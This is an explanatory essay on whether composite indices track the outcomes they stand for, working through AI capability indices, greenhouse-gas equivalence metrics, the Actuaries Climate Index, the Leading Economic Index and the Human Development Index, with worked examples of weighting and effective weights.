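# Do composite AI capability and risk indices track what drives outcomes?

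## What is a composite index, and what would make one valid?

A composite index is one number computed from several measurements by a stated rule. For example, the United Nations has published the Human Development Index, which scores countries, every year since 1990. In AI, the company Artificial Analysis averages each AI model's scores on a set of benchmarks (fixed collections of test tasks, each with a scoring method). The research organisation Epoch AI uses many benchmarks to estimate a single capability score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Other AI indices compare countries or rate the risks that AI developers create. Forecasters, buyers and governments treat these indices as summaries of something that matters to them.

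Suppose a new model's published score is five points higher than its predecessor's. The new model may do more of the work a reader wants done, it may only do better on a test that has little to do with that work, or the publisher may have changed the scale. To tell these cases apart, the reader has to know how the publisher calculated the score and what evidence connects it to what the reader cares about.

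### From three measurements to one score

An *indicator* is a single measurement used in an index. The *outcome* is what the reader cares about, such as output, revenue or harm. A *driver* is a quantity whose change causes a change in the outcome. An indicator may also be a driver, but combining it with other indicators in an index doesn't make it one.

For example, the outcome a software firm cares about might be how much finished programming work a model will deliver. A publisher might offer an index with three indicators: the share of questions the model answers correctly on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the share of programming tasks it completes, and the length in minutes of the longest task it completes reliably.

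Percentages and minutes do not add up, so the publisher first *normalises* them, that is, puts them on a common scale. A common method, min–max, turns a raw value $x$ into

$$I = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here the publisher sets the exam's floor at 25%, the score from guessing, and its ceiling at 100%. The range is 0% to 100% for programming and 0 to 120 minutes for task length. The publisher then gives the three indicators *weights* of 50%, 30% and 20%, and *aggregates* them by multiplying each normalised value by its weight and adding the results.

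| | Exam (50%) | Programming (30%) | Task length (20%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 85% | 20% | 60 min | |
| Model A, normalised | 80 | 20 | 50 | 56 |
| Model B, raw | 70% | 50% | 48 min | |
| Model B, normalised | 60 | 50 | 40 | 53 |

Model A gains five points if its exam score rises from 85% to 92.5%. It also gains five points if it completes about 37% of the programming tasks instead of 20%, or if its task length grows from 60 to 90 minutes. The firm would pay for the programming gain but might get nothing from the exam gain. If the publisher raises the ceiling for task length from 120 to 240 minutes, Model A loses five points even though the model hasn't changed. A firm that buys by rank chooses Model A, even though it completes less than half as many programming tasks as Model B.

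The standard manual for this kind of work is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps:

1. Develop a theoretical framework that defines the concept.
2. Select the indicators.
3. Fill in missing data.
4. Study how the indicators vary together.
5. Normalise them.
6. Weight and aggregate them.
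7. Test how far the result depends on the choices made so far.
8. Take the index apart again to find what moves it.
9. Compare it with other measures.
10. Present it.

The arithmetic above covers only steps 5 and 6. Defining the concept and choosing indicators may take up to two thirds of the time needed to build an index, according to the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*.

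The OECD handbook describes weights as "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. Most readers also misunderstand what the weights mean. In a weighted sum, they determine how much of a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another. With weights of 50% for the exam and 30% for programming, one normalised point gained on the exam makes up for a loss of one and two thirds points on programming. Gross domestic product also combines unlike things, but economists can take its weights from relative prices. No market prices exam accuracy against completed code, so the publisher of a capability index has to choose the weights some other way.

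### Does the trait cause the scores, or do the scores make up the concept?

Two indices can use the same arithmetic and still need quite different evidence, because the number stands for a different sort of thing.

In a *reflective* index, one hidden trait causes all the indicators. An ability test is the usual example: a pupil's skill at arithmetic produces the right answers, and scores on different questions rise and fall together because they share that cause. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, gives the general equation, which for a single indicator comes to

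$$y_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ is the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly it moves indicator $y_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is peculiar to that indicator.

In a *formative* index, the indicators together make up the concept, as health, schooling and income do in a development index. They need not reflect a hidden quantity. The score is $c = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, with weights $w$ that someone has chosen or estimated. The OECD handbook's running example, the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, combines patents, royalties, internet use, technology exports, telephones, electricity, schooling and science enrolment in this way. Finland and Japan have similar overall scores, 74 and 70, but very different component scores. Finland gets 19 out of 100 on patents and 100 on university enrolment, while Japan gets 100 and 36.

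Testing a reflective index means checking whether its indicators move together in the pattern a common cause would produce. Dropping one of many indicators makes the index less precise but leaves the concept largely intact. Agreement among indicators doesn't test a formative index, since the builder may have picked them because they differ. The relevant tests are whether the indicators cover the concept, whether each is relevant, how much the result changes when one is removed, and how the total relates to things outside the index. Removing an indicator from a formative index also changes the concept being measured. For example, removing electricity from the Technology Achievement Index changes what "technology achievement" means.

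Even in the reflective case, a good statistical fit does not prove that indicators have a common cause. Kruasom points out that they can also move together because they share a method or wording. The formative approach is also disputed. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2015) defends the idea that indicators can cause a hidden variable, rather than merely add up to a score, against a backlash within its own field. The OECD handbook left the relation between the two kinds of indicator to future editions.

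AI indices come in both forms. The ECI uses item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty on one common scale, so it assumes an underlying capability. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average and doesn't need that assumption. The choice of method can change how AI models score. In *Position*, a paper that calls for evaluations grounded in an explicit theory of capability, Jo and Wilson (2026) note that plain averaging treats every question as equally informative. Under IRT, two AI models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability estimates because they failed on different questions.

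### Four inferences between a test and a decision

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it claims to measure. Researchers in educational testing have gone further and asked what has to hold before anyone may act on a score. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an evaluation of the claims that people base on a score, so that the same test can support one claim and fail another. His scheme has four inferences. For the software firm they run like this:

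1. *Scoring*: the recorded mark captures the performance. This fails if the grading program rejects correct code, or if the model met the answers during training.
2. *Generalisation*: the score on these tasks stands for the score on all the tasks that the test might have contained. The evidence is how the test's makers sampled the tasks, how many there are, and how consistent the results are.
3. *Extrapolation*: performance on the test stands for performance in real life, where the firm's code base is old and its requests are vague.
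4. *Decision*: acting on the score (buying Model A because 56 beats 53) serves the firm's purpose.

Most AI indices are built from benchmarks, so they inherit any flaws in the early inferences. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which makes extrapolation to real-world use harder to justify. In 61.2% of cases the concept being tested combined several abilities, so an index of benchmarks is often a composite of composites. The review covers only articles from 2024 or earlier, and two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected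 agreement of 0.52). It also recorded whether articles offered evidence of validity, not whether that evidence was good.

Some benchmarks are mislabelled. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same concept rank models similarly. One accuracy measure from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, produced a ranking closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. An index that included this score under "bias" would partly be measuring reasoning. Disagreement between two tests with the same label is harder to interpret, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, because each may measure a different and legitimate sense of a vague word.

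Kane holds that strong support for one inference cannot make up for weak support for another. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adds that two well-supported inferences may not combine into one argument. For example, a benchmark of a model answering legal questions on its own and a trial of lawyers checking a research tool's memos are both about "legal work", but the result of one may not serve as a premise for the other. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them. Magesh and colleagues then measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

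Some accounts of validity include the decision made from a score, but Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* argues that what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified are separate questions, which testers have wrongly combined under the word "validity". For readers of AI indices, both positions lead to much the same practice, because an accurate measure of ability still needs a separate case before it can guide a purchase or a law.

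### Four claims that readers draw from an index

The weakest claim is about *order*, for example that Model A is more capable than Model B. It requires sound scoring and a score gap larger than the error. In the invented index, an error of 4.5 percentage points on Model A's exam result is enough to erase its three-point lead.

A claim about *size* says, for instance, that Model A's lead over B is half of B's lead over C. This needs an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, and a scale can rank models correctly without meeting that condition. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how the distances between models can change while their order barely does. It builds a capability scale from public benchmark scores and uses it to estimate how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality. Removing six benchmarks with signs of possible training-data contamination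 left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Yet the estimated yearly fall in log price shrank by 0.40 under one treatment of measurement error and by 0.51 under another. Under a third, the shift was 0.17, with an interval that included zero. For comparison, the paper's headline estimate of the fall was 0.51 a year.

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a measurement forecasts something that was not used to build it. A ranking alone can predict another ranking, but forecasting *how much* more work a model will deliver requires meaningful distances between scores and a tested relation between those distances and the work. The OECD handbook compares the Technology Achievement Index with income per head across OECD countries and finds that the two share 47% of their variation. It also warns that such a figure can be misleadingly high, because many composites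 include the quantity they are compared with and because a builder can choose weights that raise the correlation.

The most demanding claim is that *changing a driver* changes the outcome, so that if a developer or a government raises this indicator, the outcome will follow. An indicator can predict an outcome well without causing it. The handbook notes in its own example that technology may make countries rich, or rich countries may buy more technology. Similarly, exam scores might predict programming output across today's models because better-trained models do well at both. If so, a developer who drilled a model on exam questions would raise its index score without improving its programming. To support the causal claim, researchers have to change the driver, or find a case where it changed for unrelated reasons, and see whether the outcome changes too.

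### Three ways for an index to miss its outcome

An index and its outcome can come to move differently, a *mismatch*, even when every indicator is accurate.

The *effective weights* may be wrong. The 50% that the publisher assigns to the exam is a nominal weight. An indicator's effective weight is the share of the variation in the index that it accounts for, which depends on how much the models differ on it. If every model scores between 84% and 86% on the exam, the exam can separate them by little more than one index point, whereas a spread from 20% to 80% on programming separates them by 18. Overlap between indicators also distorts the weights. In an index of e-business readiness, the OECD handbook found a correlation of 0.88 between the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website. The correlation doesn't show whether these are two real aspects of adoption or one counted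 twice, because that depends on the concept the index is meant to measure.

The *combination rule* may be wrong. A weighted sum is a form of *compensatory aggregation*, in which a high score on one indicator offsets a low score on another. If programming work needs every ability at once, an excellent exam result should not make up for rarely finishing a task. A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the indicators instead of adding them, penalises such imbalance. With the same normalised values and weights, it gives Model A 48 and Model B 52, which reverses their ranking. It still allows some compensation. Where no amount of one thing can make up for the lack of another, the handbook recommends methods that allow none.

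An index may also omit a driver, or keep its old weights after the drivers have shifted. Norway is much richer than its Technology Achievement Index would suggest, because the index has no indicator for oil. For the software firm, the missing driver could be the cost of running the model or the hours that staff spend checking its code. Those hours may hardly matter while the model writes little code, then become the main limit on output once it writes a lot. Updating the weights to follow such a shift has a drawback, because one number cannot suit both readers who track changes over time and readers who set priorities. According to the OECD handbook, constant weights are acceptable when the aim is to follow a set of variables over time, but the weights should change when the aim is to set priorities.

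## How did composite climate and economic measures come apart from what they stood for?

Most AI indices are too new to have a long record of comparison with the outcomes they stand for, but some climate and economic measures have one. Four of these measures diverged from what readers thought they measured, and critics have worked out, at least roughly, where each went wrong.

### Carbon dioxide equivalents and methane

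Governments report greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. To convert a gas, they multiply its mass by its global warming potential (GWP). This is the extra heat that a single release of the gas traps over a set period, divided by the heat that the same mass of carbon dioxide traps:

$$E_{\mathrm{CO_2e}} = E \times \mathrm{GWP}_H$$

Here $H$ is the period in years. The Kyoto Protocol adopted a 100-year period, and GWP100 has since become the default for climate policy and carbon footprints. With methane's GWP100 at 28, a country's emissions total is a weighted sum that counts each tonne of carbon dioxide as 1 and each tonne of methane as 28.

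Those weights describe one-off releases. Most real sources, such as a cattle herd, keep emitting for decades, and over that time methane and carbon dioxide accumulate very differently. Methane lasts about 12 years in the air on average. If a new source emits one tonne a year, natural processes remove about a twelfth of its accumulated methane each year, so the amount in the air stops growing at about 12 tonnes. It reaches 9.7 tonnes after 20 years and 12.0 after 100. Between years 20 and 100, the running total of carbon dioxide equivalent rises fivefold, from 560 to 2,800 tonnes, while the methane in the air grows by less than a quarter. The running total is the right measure for carbon dioxide itself. Much of each tonne stays in the air for millennia, so a steady source keeps adding to the stock, and temperature rises roughly in proportion to everything emitted so far.

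Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstrating GWP*, ran both kinds of source through a simple climate model. Steady methane emissions caused most of their warming in the first few decades, then a little more as the climate slowly finished adjusting. When they cut methane emissions to zero over 50 years, the temperature fell, but the running total of carbon dioxide equivalents kept rising. GWP100 therefore got both the direction and the size of the temperature change wrong. The error also affects plans for which gas to cut first. In another pair of runs, one gas stopped in year 50 and the other in year 100. The final total of equivalents was the same in either order, but the long-run temperature was lower when carbon dioxide stopped first.

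In 2016 Allen and colleagues proposed a different use of the same conversion factor, called GWP\*, which treats a *change* in the rate of methane emissions like a one-off release of carbon dioxide. Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants*, added a second term for the slow part of the climate's response:

$$E^{\ast}(t) = \left( r\,\frac{\Delta E}{\Delta t}\,H + s\,E(t) \right) \times \mathrm{GWP}_H$$

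$\Delta E$ is the change in the emission rate over the preceding $\Delta t = 20$ years, and the two terms have weights $r = 0.75$ and $s = 0.25$. For methane, with $H = 100$ and a GWP100 of 28, this comes to

$$E^{\ast}(t) = 112\,E(t) - 105\,E(t-20)$$

*Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation* (Smith, Cain and Allen, 2021) later derived the coefficients from the heat balance alone, without fitting them to temperature, and raised them to 128 and 120. The larger coefficients match modelled warming better under ambitious emission cuts but worse when emissions stay high.

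With the 2019 coefficients, the source that emits one tonne a year looks like this:

| Years since the source began | Methane in the air (t) | Running total, GWP100 (t) | Running total, GWP\* (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | 280 | 1,120 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 560 | 2,240 |
| 50 | 11.8 | 1,400 | 2,450 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| 200 | 12.0 | 5,600 | 3,500 |

The two totals are equal at 100 years. For a new, steady source, that is about the only time GWP100 gives the right amount of warming. It understates the warming before then and overstates it afterwards.

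GWP\* fits warming better than GWP100, but it makes a source's score depend on its past emissions. *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’* (Cain, Shine and colleagues, 2021) describes three sources that each emit one tonne of methane a year. One has done so for a long time, one has just started, and one has just come down from two tonnes. GWP100 scores each at 28 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. Under GWP\*, the old source gets 7, while for the first 20 years the new one gets 112 and the reduced one gets −98.

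Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, object to this. They accept GWP\* for the world as a whole, where it ties emissions closely to temperature. For single countries they call it "grandfathering", meaning that a country's past emissions entitle it to future ones. A rich country whose methane emissions are high but slowly falling gets a low or even negative score, while a poorer country whose emissions are rising from a low base gets a high one. The first two columns below give their 2015 methane figures in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per person.

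| Country | GWP100 | GWP\*, original form | GWP\*, 2019 form |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| India | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Rogelj and Schleussner used the earlier formula, which had only the rate-of-change term. The last column converts their figures to the 2019 formula by adding a quarter of the GWP100 value to three quarters of the original GWP\* value. This conversion puts New Zealand back above China, but Australia and the United States stay below zero, so the objection still holds.

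Trading under the original GWP\* is another concern. If New Zealand halved its methane between 2015 and 2035, it would receive an extra allowance equal to about two and a half years of its carbon dioxide emissions. The score also depends heavily on the baseline, and can exceed 40 tonnes per person if the formula compares New Zealand's methane with zero instead of with the country's own past.

Cain, Shine and colleagues reply that a metric measures warming and governments decide who should pay for it. Using GWP\* does not oblige anyone to treat past emissions as a right. Annual carbon dioxide figures also leave out past emissions, so two countries with equal emissions today may have caused very different amounts of warming. GWP100 has not been a fixed standard either, since its value for methane has ranged from 21 to 34. Rogelj and Schleussner (2021) published a rebuttal, *Reply to Comment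 on*, in the same journal.

The two sides mostly agree about the physics, but one wants a number that predicts temperature and the other wants every tonne to count the same whoever emits it. No single total can do both when the warming from a tonne depends on earlier emissions. GWP100 at least counts every tonne the same way, and Lynch and colleagues grant that its designers never meant it to be summed over the years and read as warming.

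### The Actuaries Climate Index

Four North American actuarial bodies launched the Actuaries Climate Index (ACI) in 2016 to track extreme weather and sea level in the United States and Canada. It has six components: the frequency of unusually high temperatures, the frequency of unusually low ones, the heaviest five-day rainfall of the month, the longest run of dry days, the frequency of strong winds, and sea level. The actuaries standardise each one by subtracting its 1961–1990 mean for that region and time of year and dividing by the standard deviation over the same years. Insurance Journal (2017) describes the index as the sum of the components divided by their number. As Chui, Choquet and Guérard, in *Deeper dive into the Actuaries Climate Index data sources*, explain, low temperatures enter with the sign reversed:

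$$\mathrm{ACI} = \frac{T_{\mathrm{high}} - T_{\mathrm{low}} + \mathrm{Rain} + \mathrm{Dry} + \mathrm{Wind} + \mathrm{Sea}}{6}$$

With equal weights, a one-standard-deviation change in dry spells has the same effect on the index as a one-standard-deviation change in wind, regardless of which does more damage. Another actuarial index, the Actuaries Institute's *Australian Actuaries Climate Index*, publishes figures for low temperatures and dry days but leaves both out of its composite.

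The American Academy of Actuaries then tried to connect the components to money. Jackson (2020), in *Actuaries Climate Risk Index*, took reported property losses in seven US regions from 1961 to 2016 and fitted an equation for each region and calendar month:

$$\mathrm{Loss} = I \times \mathrm{Exposure}^{e} \times \mathrm{Rain}^{p} \times \mathrm{Low}^{l} \times \mathrm{High}^{h} \times \mathrm{Wind}^{w}$$

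Exposure is the value of the property at risk, $I$ is a scaling constant, and the exponents measure how strongly losses respond to each variable. Jackson left out sea level, mainly because one region had no measure of it. Jackson also left out dry days, partly because they explained very little in early trials.

The model explained 62% of the variation in the logarithm of losses but only 3% of the variation in dollar losses. On a log scale, predicting $1 million for a $10 million month is as large an error as predicting $1 billion for a $10 billion month, so a model can score well by getting ordinary months roughly right. The dollar total depends on a few catastrophes, mostly windstorms. Windstorms strike small areas, but the ACI's wind component averages over regions several states wide, and Jackson found it a poor guide to large losses.

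Even the 62% overstates the weather's contribution, because the equation also includes exposure. Jackson fitted each equation to only 56 observations and kept the statistically significant variables, which tends to improve the apparent fit. The exponents also changed sharply from month to month within a region, for no reason he could find. The results were weaker when he used the standardised values that the ACI uses.

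Using this model, Jackson estimated that unusual weather added about 24 billion dollars to US property losses between 1991 and 2016, or 3.3% of the total after adjusting for exposure. The wider of his two 90% intervals runs from 2 billion to 45 billion. Losses have grown mostly because there is more property in the path of the weather and it is worth more. An earlier study of US storm losses, which Jackson cites, estimated that such social and economic changes had about three times the effect of the climate.

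None of this makes the ACI a bad measure of weather, and its developers can fairly say that they promised nothing else. Doug Collins, who chaired the committee that developed it, told Insurance Journal that it was an educational tool, and Ferrero, in *Season of Change*, calls it a monitoring tool. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, notes that only the separate risk index includes population and property values. Problems arise when readers treat the weather index as a proxy for losses. *Measuring climate change from an actuarial perspective*, a survey of insurance uses, advises insurers to measure climate risk with this type of index, much as they measure inflation with the consumer price index, but adds that they still need to study how the index relates to claims.

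### The Leading Economic Index

The ACI describes conditions as they are. The Leading Economic Index (LEI) makes a claim about the future, so events can show it to be wrong. The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes it monthly to give early notice of turns in the US economy. It combines ten series, among them working hours in manufacturing, stock prices, building permits, a credit index and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The Conference Board takes each series' change over the month, scales it so that jumpy series don't swamp steady ones, and adds the results:

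$$\Delta \mathrm{LEI} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\Delta x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the monthly changes in series $i$. It then chains the monthly changes into a level, with 2016 set to 100. The weights thus depend on how much each series usually moves. How well a series has predicted past recessions affects whether the Conference Board includes it, but not its weight.

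The LEI fell every month from March 2022 to January 2024 and signalled a coming recession from the summer of 2022, according to Reuters' *Leading Economic Index no longer signals US recession* (2024). The Conference Board withdrew the signal in February 2024, although the index had just dropped another 0.4%. The Conference Board (2024) explained that six of the ten components had made positive contributions over the previous six months. The signal therefore depended on how widely the components were falling as well as how far the total had fallen. A month later The Conference Board (2024) reported a rise of 0.1%, the first in two years.

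Meanwhile, the economy was growing faster than average, according to MarketWatch's *Leading index for U.S. economy posts first increase in two years* (2024). The same article gives the best argument for having believed the signal. The index had fallen for longer only twice, in 1973–75 and 2007–09, and both declines came with recessions, though two cases are very little evidence.

MarketWatch says the index missed because the period after the pandemic broke with normal economic patterns, but that describes the miss more than it explains it. The index's components suggest two more specific explanations. When the index fell in January 2024, the Conference Board named two causes, shorter hours in manufacturing and the negative gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Services make up most of the US economy, and households shifted their spending from goods back to services after the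 lockdowns, so a slump in goods could have lowered the index without a wider downturn. The negative interest-rate gap may also have had a different cause than usual. The gap usually turns negative when investors expect a downturn and lower rates to follow. In 2022 and 2023, the Federal Reserve was raising short-term rates quickly to fight inflation, and investors could have expected lower rates later just because they expected inflation to fade. Both explanations are plausible, and one false alarm isn't enough evidence to decide between them.

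After withdrawing the signal, the Conference Board still read the falling index as a sign of "headwinds to economic activity". That claim is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction of recession, since an economy can grow despite headwinds.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) builds its Human Development Index (HDI) from life expectancy, schooling and income per head. It takes the logarithm of income, then rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1, which gives $L$, $S$ and $Y$. Until 2010 the index was their arithmetic mean, $(L + S + Y)/3$. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean, $(L \times S \times Y)^{1/3}$, because the arithmetic mean lets a gain in one dimension offset a loss in another at a constant rate.

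Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out what this did to the implied price of a year of life. Suppose a country's life expectancy falls by one year. How much extra income per person would keep its HDI where it was? For a country with income $y$ and life expectancy $\ell$, differentiating the two versions of the index gives

$$\text{arithmetic: } \frac{y \ln (y_{\max}/y_{\min})}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}} \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \frac{y \ln (y/y_{\min})}{\ell - \ell_{\min}}$$

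where "max" and "min" mark the ends of each scale. To see the difference, take an invented scale that runs from 185 to 111,000 dollars for income and from 20 to 85 years for life expectancy, and two invented countries:

| | Income (dollars) | Life expectancy | Price of a year, arithmetic mean | Price of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | 200 | 47 | 20 dollars | 58 cents |
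| Rich country | 50,000 | 80 | 4,900 dollars | 4,700 dollars |

The rich country's price hardly changes, while the poor country's falls by 97%. The poor country's income is just above the bottom of the scale, so its income term is close to zero. Because a geometric mean multiplies its terms, a few extra cents of income raise the mean as much as an extra year of life does.

Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the 2010 Human Development Index (HDI) valued an extra year of life at 51 cents in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3% of the country's average income. The value was 5.51 dollars in Liberia and about 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, though average incomes differed by a factor of only 460. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year in all but eight of 169 countries.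 A poor country whose health system collapsed could still raise its HDI with a little economic growth. Ravallion also calculates that the new index values extra schooling too highly, at many times its economic return.

Francisco Rodriguez defended the index against these criticisms, arguing that the monetary valuations have no bearing on the HDI and that it is a mistake even to calculate them. But Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, points out that Rodriguez also criticized the old index for assuming constant trade-offs between its components. That criticism seems inconsistent with treating trade-offs as irrelevant to the new formula.

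Zambrano (2017) has since offered a better defence of the HDI in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*. Ravallion had proposed replacing the HDI's formula with another from the economics literature. Zambrano agrees that the replacement has more sensible trade-offs, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. He traces the HDI's trade-offs and the replacement's rankings to separate assumptions, and shows how to build an index with neither fault. "Sensible" is a matter of judgement here, because no independent measure of human development exists to settle which ranking is right.

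Ravallion also criticizes a wider group of composites, which he calls "mashup indices". Their makers have little theory or established practice to guide what they include and how they weight it, so they are free to combine whatever data they can find. He wants them to be clear about what they are measuring, publish the trade-offs built into their indices, and show how much the rankings depend on their choices.

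### Which kind of mismatch was each?

A mismatch can come from the weights, the combination rule or the drivers. GWP100 has the wrong combination rule, because summing yearly emissions treats methane as if it accumulated like carbon dioxide, which it doesn't. Replacing methane's weight of 28 with another fixed weight would not fix this. Lynch and colleagues also tried a 20-year GWP and a metric based on temperature after 100 years, and found similar limitations.

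The rule for combining the HDI's components turned out to be hard to separate from their weights. When UNDP changed the rule, for a good reason, it also cut the weight on long life in the countries where lives are shortest. Ravallion found this by working through the formula, and could not have found it from outside data. Anyone can do the same with a published index before using it.

The ACI's main weakness as a guide to losses is that it omits the property exposed to the weather. Its equal weights are probably a smaller problem, since Jackson estimated the weights from the data, added exposure, and still explained only 3% of the variation in dollar losses.

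The LEI is the least certain case of the four. If the goods-and-services explanation is right, the drivers of the economy shifted after the pandemic while the index remained weighted towards manufacturing and construction. Checking the index against the long declines of 1973–75 and 2007–09 could not have revealed this problem, because the index passed both tests.

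## Do the weights in an averaged AI index mean what they say?

Readers can check the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as Ravallion checked the Human Development Index, because the company publishes its weights. Version 5.0.1, which dates from November 2026, averages nine evaluations of language models. Artificial Analysis sorts them into four categories and gives each category 25%:

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight | Private |
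|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for business projects that run over several weeks | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change an open-source program well enough for its maintainer to accept | 15% | Yes |
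| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows by typing commands | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, and decline instead of guessing wrong | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers | Yes |
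| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard expert questions | 10% | No |

An evaluation is private if its makers hold back the questions or the answers.

FrontierCode has three times the weight of GDP.pdf, so an extra percentage point on FrontierCode adds 0.15 points to a model's total, while an extra point on GDP.pdf adds 0.05. But most readers want to know which tests determine the ranking, and they can't tell that from the weights alone.

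### Turning an Elo rating into index points

Eight of the nine evaluations produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a kind of score that comes from chess and expresses how often one competitor beats another. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. To rate models on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis has other language models check each submission against pass/fail criteria and choose the better of two submissions for the same task. It combines the results into one rating, with the model GPT-5.5 at its medium setting fixed at 1000. The rating then becomes a component of the index:

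$$x = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Elo} - 500}{2000}\right)$$

"Clamp" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. GPT-5.5's rating of 1000 becomes 0.25. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812, the highest when version 5 came out, becomes 0.656 and adds 9.8 points to its total.

The 2000 in the formula works like a second weight, making 100 Elo points worth 0.75 index points. If Artificial Analysis had chosen a range of 500 to 2000 instead of 500 to 2500, the same 100 points would be worth 1 index point, though AA-Briefcase's nominal weight would still be 15%. The company reserves the right to change these limits as models improve.

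The company also freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model. Elo ratings depend on which other models are competing, so freezing them keeps old totals from changing whenever a new model arrives. But it also means that two models' components may come from ratings that the company calculated at different times against different rivals.

### Why a 15% weight isn't 15% of the influence

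Suppose an index $y$ adds up components $x_i$ with weights $w_i$. Its variance across models splits exactly into one piece for each component, $\mathrm{var}(y) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{cov}(x_i, y)$. Dividing each piece by the total gives the component's effective weight:

$$s_i = \frac{w_i\,\mathrm{cov}(x_i, y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

These shares add up to 100%. A share can be negative if models that do well overall tend to do badly on that component.

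Take two components, each with a nominal weight of 50%. Models differ a lot on the first, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and little on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two are uncorrelated, the first one's share is $0.20^2/(0.20^2 + 0.05^2)$, or 94%. If their correlation is 0.8, each piece gains the covariance between them, which is $0.8 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.008$. The first share becomes $0.048/0.0585$:

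| | Standard deviation | Nominal weight | Effective weight, uncorrelated | Effective weight, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.20 | 50% | 94% | 82% |
| Second component | 0.05 | 50% | 6% | 18% |

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings: voodoo or science?*, argue that index makers often present weights as measures of importance when they are really rates of exchange. They measure importance with the correlation ratio, the share of the variance in the index that would disappear, on average, if one component were known:

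$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{var}\big(E[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

With straight-line relations, this is the squared correlation between the component and the index. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, it is 98% for the first component and 75% for the second. The second component's 75% is much higher than its 18% because the two scores rise together. Someone who knew only a model's second score could therefore guess its total fairly well, even though that score contributes very little of the difference between two totals.

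An index maker who wanted both components to have equal effective weights could set their nominal weights at 20% and 80%. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to search for such weights when there are many components. But one point on the second component would then make up for a loss of four points on the first, and the index maker may not think it should. In general, a single set of weights can't give both the intended trade-offs between components and the intended influence of each component on the index. Effective weights also depend on which models are being compared, so the nominal weights would need revising as new models came out.

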